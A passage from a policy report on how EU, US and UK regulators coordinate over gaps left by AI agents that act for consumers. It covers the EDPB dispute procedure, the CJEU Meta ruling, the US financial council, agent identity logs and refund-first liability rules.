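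Data protection authorities have a much stronger procedure. In a cross-border case, the authority in the country where the company has its main EU base takes the lead. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which normally have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, and the lead authority must comply. The Board initially needs a two-thirds majority to decide.

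This procedure has changed the outcome of large cases. In December 2020 Ireland's authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but after the board's decision in 2021 the fine was €225 million. The Irish authority proposed no fine in a case about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, but in 2023 the board required one, and Facebook's parent company was fined €1.2 billion.

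The Facebook case took almost three years from the start of the inquiry. From 2027, an EU law adopted in late 2025 will set a general deadline of 15 months for investigations, with extensions for complex cases. The board is also limited to settling disputes about data protection law. If an agent misused a saver's data and then bought her a bad investment, the board could overrule the Irish authority on the data but could not tell a financial supervisor what to do about the investment.

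The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network binds national authorities more than the AI Board does, but less than the data protection procedure. A national consumer authority can ask another to provide information, normally within 30 days, or to stop a breach, normally within six months. For the most widespread breaches, the European Commission coordinates a joint action, which national authorities can decline to join only on limited grounds. The network often seeks a promise from the company to change its behaviour. If that fails, national authorities have to enforce the law themselves, because the network cannot impose a fine.

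In July 2021, consumer groups complained that WhatsApp was pressing users to accept new terms. In March 2023, after talks with the European Commission and the EU's network of national consumer authorities, WhatsApp promised to explain future changes more clearly and to make rejecting them as easy as accepting them. The promise applied across the EU, so consumers did not need 27 separate cases, but it did not compensate anyone.

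### When a competition case turns on data protection

The EU's most important ruling on cooperation between regulators with different remits began with a German case against Facebook. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Facebook had abused its dominant position by combining data from its own services with data about users' visits to other websites and apps. The decision depended partly on whether this broke the GDPR, which other authorities enforce. The Bundeskartellamt had worked with German data protection authorities on the case, according to the article *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023).

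Facebook's owner, Meta, challenged the decision, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a competition authority could make such a finding. In *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it could, if the finding was necessary to establish an abuse of dominance. But the EU's treaties require the authority to cooperate sincerely with the data protection authorities, and the steps it must take depend on what they have already done.

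| What the data protection authorities have done | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| Decided on the same or similar terms of use | Follow that decision |
| Made a decision whose scope is unclear | Consult them and seek their cooperation |
| Begun examining the same or similar terms | Consult them and, if necessary, wait |
| Neither investigated nor decided | Consult them before finding a breach |
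| Raised no objection, or failed to reply within a reasonable time | It may continue its own investigation |

A data protection authority cannot stop a competition case by ignoring a letter from the competition authority, which helps when a gap arises because a regulator fails to act. The competition authority must also follow an earlier decision about the same conduct, which protects companies from contradictory findings.

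The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) doubts that the duty to cooperate will always produce substantive advice from the data protection authorities. This is a reasonable concern because an overworked authority can fail to reply in time. But making the competition authority wait indefinitely would be worse for users if nobody else was investigating. The ruling did not bring a quick end to this case, which Meta and the Bundeskartellamt settled only in October 2024.

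The ruling also leaves the limits of each authority's power in place. A competition authority may consider data protection law only as part of a competition case. If the comparison firm in the savings-and-bills case were too small to dominate a market, the Dutch competition authority could not use the ruling to pursue it for misusing the subscriber's data. The treaty duty to cooperate sincerely extends beyond competition law, but the CJEU did not set out similar steps for financial or consumer authorities.

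### American councils and coalitions

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 because no agency was responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole. Its ten voting members are an insurance expert and the heads of nine federal bodies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The FTC, which has the widest power over general-purpose AI tools, is not a member. In December 2025 the council announced a working group on AI.

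Unlike the DRCF, the council can sometimes extend a regulator's authority to more companies. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, it can place a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. Congress wrote this power into law, so it is consistent with the rule that coordination cannot create powers. The council used the power on four companies, but the last of them left that supervision in 2018. The council could not readily use it on the maker of a general-purpose tool, because a company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets comes from financial activities.

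The council can also recommend stricter rules to a financial regulator, which must either adopt them or explain its refusal. That makes inaction more visible. But a duty to coordinate does not ensure that regulators set up procedures for doing so. Freeman and Rossi report that congressional auditors examined nine financial regulators after the 2010 reforms and found that seven had no written policy for coordinating their rules.

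The SEC and the CFTC have tried to work together more closely. In September 2025 their staff issued a joint statement on trading in some crypto-assets, and the agencies held a public meeting on making their rules more consistent. In March 2026 they signed a new memorandum of understanding. This should help companies that deal with both agencies, and it could help investigators follow a trade from one market to the other. It matters less to someone whose AI agent bought a product that is neither a security nor a derivative, because cooperation does not bring that product within either agency's remit.

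State attorneys general can form a coalition without anyone's permission. They usually divide the work among a few leading states, and each state relies on its own laws and its own powers to demand evidence. In 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that it had misled users about location tracking. Such a coalition can deal with a fragmentation gap, because losses too small to justify a case in one state may be large enough when forty states combine them. But the investigation took about four years, and the money went to the states, not to individual users.

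Coalitions can also act before they sue. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to leading AI companies to demand better safeguards against harmful chatbot responses. The letter was not binding, but the signatories could follow it with subpoenas and lawsuits, an option the DRCF's staff did not have after publishing a joint paper. States that disagree can stay out, so a coalition does not guarantee a single national position.

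### Backups and chains

The case for having several regulators look at the same problem goes back to a 1969 essay by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau argued that public administration also needs duplication, such as two agencies doing the same job, which reformers tended to see as waste. He thought an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own mistakes, as a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) shows.

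Suppose each regulator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous agent. If two regulators can each handle the whole case, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With three, it falls to 2.7%. Each additional regulator adds a similar cost but cuts the remaining risk by 70%, which is why Landau thought modest duplication could be a bargain.

Having several regulators does not always protect against one of them failing. When a case needs three regulators to each do a different part, it fails if any one of them does. If each has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a 100-step process that works only 36.6% of the time even though each step is 99% reliable.

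Coordination can make a chain of regulatory steps more likely to succeed. If sharing evidence and agreeing on a timetable raised each of three regulators' chance of success from 70% to 90%, the chance that all three succeeded would rise from 34% to 73%. But if one step requires a power that nobody has, the chain cannot succeed. Adding backup regulators does not help if none of them has that power.

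Landau's insurance also depends on regulators making their mistakes independently. If three regulators rely on the same incomplete account from an AI company, they will probably all miss the same problem. Duplicate powers can also lead to inaction. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam, who argues that the most common result of duplicate powers is that agencies abdicate responsibility. Duplication therefore needs some coordination to be useful, but too much could remove its benefits, because regulators that always adopt a common view stop checking one another.

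Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", because agencies with related jobs rarely duplicate each other exactly. They identify agencies with the same function, agencies that each handle part of a larger whole, agencies with different missions that must cooperate, and agencies that must all approve a decision. The best coordination tool depends on the arrangement. Joint rules suit agencies that regulate the same companies, while a duty to consult suits an agency that might otherwise overlook another's concerns. Memoranda are useful for dividing work, but someone above the agencies may have to settle serious disagreements.

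### What coordination can do about a gap

Freeman and Rossi also write that coordination can help to "plug gaps", which is true of only some of the six kinds of gap that agents can create.

| Kind of gap | What coordination can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Combine complaints so that regulators see the full harm | Make a regulator give the case priority |
| Evidence | Let regulators share records, where the law allows it | Produce records that nobody kept or can obtain |
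| Inaction | Choose a lead regulator and check on its progress | Force it to act, without a binding rule |
| Responsibility | Compare the accounts of companies that blame one another | Make a company answerable if no law does |
| Coverage | Identify the missing rule | Supply it |
| Powers | Pass the case to a regulator with the right power | Create a power that none of them has |

The British version of the savings-and-bills case would test all six. If the four members of the DRCF discussed the subscriber's complaint together, they could discover that one tool was behind the investment, the broadband contract and the messages to her contacts. The ICO might obtain the comparison firm's records and, if a gateway allowed it, show them to the FCA. The CMA could agree to lead an investigation into what the tool's maker had promised its customers.

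She might still not recover her £8,000 if the tool's choice of product was not a regulated activity. The other three regulators could not give the FCA the power to act, even if they wanted it to. The CMA could seek redress only if the maker had broken consumer law, and the tool might have made a poor choice without misleading anyone or breaking its terms. Even if the four regulators agreed on what had gone wrong, they might still need Parliament or the Treasury to change the law before they could deal with the next case.

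## What would close the gaps?

Some gaps will need new legislation to close, while others need better records or a clear rule about who pays. The Mills review makes detailed proposals for Britain, but the FCA's board and executive decide which ones to pursue, and several would then need the government or Parliament to act.

### More powers for existing regulators

Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for wider powers under three sets of rules.

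The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury choose a single activity for regulation. The FCA can then write rules for anyone who carries it out, without requiring them to get full authorisation. The Treasury used this regime for the public-offer rules that now cover mini-bonds like LCF's, and it could also designate the activity of buying savings products on a consumer's instructions. The FCA could then require the maker of a general-purpose AI tool to disclose commissions, keep records and get confirmation before moving large sums, without regulating the tool's other functions, such as suggesting recipes. Mills also wants the FCA to have direct powers under the regime, which now depends on the Treasury.

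This is the most direct remedy for the coverage gap in the savings-and-bills case. But it would not by itself get the subscriber her £8,000 back, because the Treasury would also have to decide whether the ombudsman could hear complaints about companies the FCA has not authorised.

The critical third parties regime covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Mills wants to extend it beyond systemic issues. Many banks may depend on the same model. If an update makes that model worse at judging loan applications, each bank may notice only a slight change, and the pattern may go unnoticed until many customers have suffered. Overseeing the supplier would help regulators get evidence of the pattern. But the regime covers what suppliers provide to financial firms, so it wouldn't cover the tool that the subscriber bought directly from its maker.

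Mills proposes giving the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA decide consumer cases without going to court and set rules of conduct for technology companies with entrenched market power. With such powers, the FCA might stop a dominant assistant from ranking savings accounts by the commission they pay. However, the conduct rules apply only to very large companies, and only to some of what they sell. When the CMA brought Google's search service under them in October 2025, it left out the Gemini assistant.

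If a regulator can extend its own remit, Parliament loses some control over it. Mills suggests that the FCA intervene gradually, when there is evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or companies exploiting the boundary. That would restrain the FCA, but if it waits for evidence of harm, some consumers will be harmed before it acts, as LCF's investors were. It might be better to leave designation to the Treasury, whose regulations Parliament can reject, and give the Treasury a deadline for answering the FCA's requests.

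The FCA can also use its present powers to act on some problems outside its perimeter. In his June speech, Rathi recalled that buy-now-pay-later credit took about six years to come inside the perimeter, but that the FCA intervened sooner. In 2022 it used general consumer law to get four of those lenders to change potentially unfair contract terms. It could examine the terms of companies that make AI agents in the same way.

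On 24 November the FCA took a firmer position on agents than in October, when it asked for disclaimers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. It may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, promotes financial products, arranges credit or gives financial advice, and the FCA says it will act against unauthorised services if necessary. This should deter some companies from moving customers' money without permission, but it does not settle when a general-purpose tool's suggestions amount to advice. The proposal for wider powers also lacks its most obvious sponsor, because the FCA has said it will not call for new legislation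 on AI.

### A central AI regulator

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights received a large amount of evidence in favour of a dedicated AI regulator or oversight body. On 4 February 2026 it put the idea to Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law. In the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with pharmaceuticals, another large industry whose products can do great good or great damage, and argued that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. None of the three bodies can approve or refuse an AI product before its launch. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO cannot veto them.

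The comparison with medicines is useful in one respect, because a medicine's maker has to show that it is safe before the public takes it, whereas the public finds out about an agent's faults by using it. But a medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, and trials can measure how well it treats them. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of uses. A regulator could test whether an agent stays within spending limits or resists malicious instructions, but could not test every task a customer might give it. Medicines regulators also leave other bodies to discipline doctors and compensate patients, so even a strong AI regulator would work alongside other bodies.

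Andrew Breeze of Ofcom described the choice as whether AI is more like electricity, which governments mostly regulate through the sectors that use it, or more like medicine. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom the matters Ofcom understands. Someone would then have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot was a companion or a therapist. A central body would therefore add another boundary, and companies would have a reason to argue about which side of it they were on.

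Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. The EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom, by contrast, had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. A central body could lend experts to poorer regulators, but it could also hire experts away from them.

When asked about gaps in regulation, Breeze could not immediately think of an AI matter that none of the three regulators covered, but did mention new products at or beyond the edge of Ofcom's remit. That was a fair description of their remits, since the ICO could investigate what Ofcom could not in the Grok case. It is less informative about redress, because none of the three could order anyone to repay the subscriber's savings.

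A central regulator would close a coverage gap only if Parliament gave it rules of its own to enforce. The most useful version might be a small body with power over agents in areas that no other regulator covers. The FCA could keep its work on investments and the ICO its work on data, and Parliament could see from the new body's cases where the other remits fall short.

Since a 2023 white paper, the government has left AI mainly to existing regulators. In July 2026, Mills noted that Britain had neither a dedicated AI regulator nor a cross-sector AI law, and concluded that coordination was "an imperative". The regulators have continued to coordinate. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. In a letter that the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November, the four regulators told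 the Chancellor and other ministers about their joint work and what they expect of companies that launch agents.

### A lead regulator that must take a case or pass it on

A smaller reform would leave every remit as it is and make one regulator answerable for each complaint. For example, the law could require the first regulator that receives a complaint about an agent to either accept it or refer it to another regulator, with reasons, within 20 working days. If the second regulator also refused, an umpire would choose between them. The regulator responsible for the complaint would collect information from the others and keep the complainant informed.

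Mills's recommendations on coordination do not go this far. They include clear responsibilities, more formal use of existing arrangements and closer work on agents through the DRCF. But parts of the mechanism already exist. The CMA can decide which regulator takes a competition case when they disagree, and the EU's AI Office has four months to answer national authorities. A British version for agents could also require an explanation to the person harmed.

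The choice of default lead regulator matters because the obvious candidate may have no power to act. The subscriber's largest loss would suggest the FCA, but it may be unable to act against the tool's maker. The CMA would be a better default for general-purpose tools in Britain because it can look at the whole service. The FCA could lead when an authorised firm runs the agent.

A lead regulator could have a duty to accept cases without having to investigate every one. Regulators would object that the duty could take up their time with disputes over £240 exit fees, but a lead regulator could group complaints by product, so that 300 people with the same problem appeared as one case. It would still have to ration its time, and publishing its reasons for closing a group without action would let the public see how it did so.

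The deadline would be realistic only if the lead could decide alone. The AI and Digital Hub was slow partly because every regulator involved had to approve each answer. Deciding who should handle a complaint is much simpler than agreeing on what the law requires, so it should not need approval from all four regulators.

### Shared incident reports and a joint response plan

Britain's financial authorities have a framework for responding together to major disruptions. Mills suggests they consider a protocol for AI incidents that spread through shared models or suppliers. It could set out when to escalate an incident, who does what and how to communicate. The authorities could rehearse it with foreign counterparts. Mills notes that recent incidents can be widespread without threatening the financial system, and may involve bodies that earlier plans left out.

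It would also help to involve the organisations that handle complaints and compensation. Mills recommends that the Financial Ombudsman Service, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme and pensions bodies consider AI together through an existing network, the Wider Implications Framework. The ombudsman may see the same agent in several unrelated disputes before any supervisor notices it.

Reports of near misses could reveal a problem even earlier. Suppose an agent tries to move £80,000 instead of £8,000, and the bank's payment limit stops it. Nobody loses money or complains, but customers of a bank with a higher limit may use the same agent. The FCA wants firms to report near misses. It has some experience to build on, since Rathi said 98% of the operational incidents firms reported to it last year involved technology or cyber problems.

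The FCA's reporting rules mainly bind the firms it supervises, but the makers of general-purpose tools often hold the most useful logs. A shared system without those companies would miss much of what happened between a user's instruction and her bank's payment. Including them would probably require legislation.

Companies fear that a candid report will become evidence against them. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Regulators could protect reports of an AI agent's near misses in a similar way. They should not protect reports when a customer lost money, because the customer may need the report to make a claim.

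Mills also wants the FCA to use AI to look for patterns in complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms. The FCA already uses a billion rows of data a day to search for market abuse. More data would help with fragmentation, but the FCA may not have the power to deal with every pattern it finds.

### Agent identity, recorded authority and action logs

When an agent contacts a British bank, the bank may have no reliable way to tell who is responsible for it or whether it is an impostor. The UK does not require anyone to verify agents and keeps no register of the companies that run them, as Mills points out. A scheme to fix this needs three records:

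- the identity of the agent and of the person or company behind it
- the authority its user gave it, including limits, an expiry date and a way to cancel
- the actions it took and their results.

Suppose the subscriber gave her tool permission for 30 days to move up to £2,000 at a time between accounts with deposit protection. If it then tried to pay £8,000 for a product without that protection, her bank could check the permission, see that the payment broke two of its limits, and ask her before sending the money. If the payment went through anyway, the records would show who had ignored the limits.

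But if she had authorised the tool only to "improve the return on my savings", the payment might pass every check and she would lose the same £8,000. The scheme's protection depends on the limits users set, and many people will accept the defaults. Regulators should therefore care about those defaults at least as much as the technical standard.

Companies are already building identity systems for AI agents. Mills describes two groups of systems that do not work together, one for shopping and payments and the other for businesses' internal systems. If a user cancels an agent's authority on one platform, the agent may still have it on another. Each platform's rules may also determine who pays for a mistake.

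Mills gives the FCA four options for a common framework:

| Option | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol for firms that build agents | Could start before wider reforms | May cover only finance |
| Standards within Open Finance, a plan to let people share more of their financial data | Builds on work already under way | May arrive after agents are widespread |
| International principles | Suits agents that work across borders | Needs many countries to agree |
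| A protocol for the whole economy, perhaps through the DRCF | Could cover a complete task | May exceed the FCA's powers or capacity |

He recommends standards within Open Finance, either alone or in sequence with a protocol. In April, Rusu also presented Open Finance as the foundation of a more intelligent financial system. This approach is the practical choice for the FCA, but it would not cover two of the subscriber's four steps, the broadband contract and the messages to her contacts. Recording those steps would require the whole-economy option. The FCA could make that option easier to adopt later by choosing a format that telecoms companies and shops can also use.

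The FCA is acting before a standard is finished. Albu reports that it expects financial firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. In the meantime, Mills expects that a firm unsure of who would bear a loss will ask the customer to confirm each step, which is safer at first but risks consent fatigue.

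The checks would have to be automatic because agents initiate too many transactions for people to review. Mills cites 120 million in one week of February 2026 on Alipay, the Chinese payment service. A log of so many purchases would also reveal a lot about people's lives. Each company could keep its own records, marked with a shared code so that an investigator could connect them after a complaint. That would avoid a central database like the one the SEC struggled to finish, but it depends on every company keeping its records.

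Somebody also has to understand the records. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let the ICO require technical reports and compel witnesses for the first time. An independent report on how an agent reached a decision could help a court more than the agent's raw logs.

### Refund first, argue later

Under all of these proposals, the victim would still have to wait while regulators or companies established who was at fault. Under a refund rule, one designated company would have to repay the victim promptly and could then recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Britain has used this approach for payment scams and in two areas closer to AI agents.

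Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for many purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. If a furniture shop fails to deliver a sofa, the customer can claim from her card company, which can then pursue the shop. Similarly, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. In both cases, the person harmed can claim without having to find out which company made the mistake.

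When an agent causes a loss, the company that offers it to the customer should normally pay first, because that company can change the agent's instructions, limit what it buys and choose which other agents it deals with. A bank is easier for a British customer to reach and more likely to have the money, but it may see only a single payment that looks valid. Banks already object to paying for scams that begin in other industries.

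The makers of agents may be small, foreign or insolvent, so the rule would need compulsory insurance or a shared fund. Banks could help enforce it by refusing payment instructions from agents without cover. A foreign company could ignore a British regulator, but its agent would be of little use to British savers if no bank accepted its instructions.

The hardest part would be deciding which losses qualify. If every disappointing purchase qualified, customers would keep the gains from risky investments and pass the losses to the company that made the agent. A narrower rule could cover payments beyond what the user was recorded as allowing, purchases influenced by an undisclosed commission, and losses for which the company cannot produce a record of what the user allowed. Careful logs would then protect the company, whereas today they may mainly provide evidence against it.

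On those terms, the subscriber could recover the £8,000 if the tool had exceeded her recorded limits or its maker had taken a secret commission. She would have no claim if she had clearly authorised an uninsured investment and it failed for ordinary reasons.

The cost would depend on how often agents go wrong. If one customer in 10,000 had a covered loss each year and the average loss was £2,000, refunds would cost 20p per customer a year. If one in 100 did, refunds would cost £20 per customer, which might price some cheap services out of the market. Without the rule, the same losses would fall on a few customers, who are usually less able to absorb them than the company and its insurer.

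### The case for no new rules

New rules may be premature. Mills received 140 written submissions, and respondents mainly wanted to know how the existing system applies to AI. Rathi argued in June that traditional rule-making will no longer work in some areas. A detailed rule for agents that ask before every purchase might make little sense for agents with standing permission to spend. There is also little evidence so far that agents are costing consumers money.

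This is a good argument against prescribing how an agent must work. It is weaker against a duty to refer complaints or a refund rule, because neither depends on the technology. Respondents to a review published in July also could not have had much experience of personal agents like OpenAI's dots, which appeared in September. Governments could test the easier proposals first. Regulators can agree which of them leads by default and start pooling reports before Parliament decides on new powers, and the cases they collect would show whether those powers are needed.

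The table rates each proposal against the six kinds of gap, assuming that regulators apply it competently.

| Proposal | Coverage | Responsibility | Fragmentation | Evidence | Powers | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider powers for existing regulators | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Central AI regulator | Only with new rules | Only with new rules | Partly | Partly | Only with new powers | Partly |
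| Lead regulator that must accept or refer | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Shared incident reports and response plan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Agent identity, recorded authority and logs | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Refund first, recover later | For refunds only | Yes | Partly | Partly | For refunds only | Partly |
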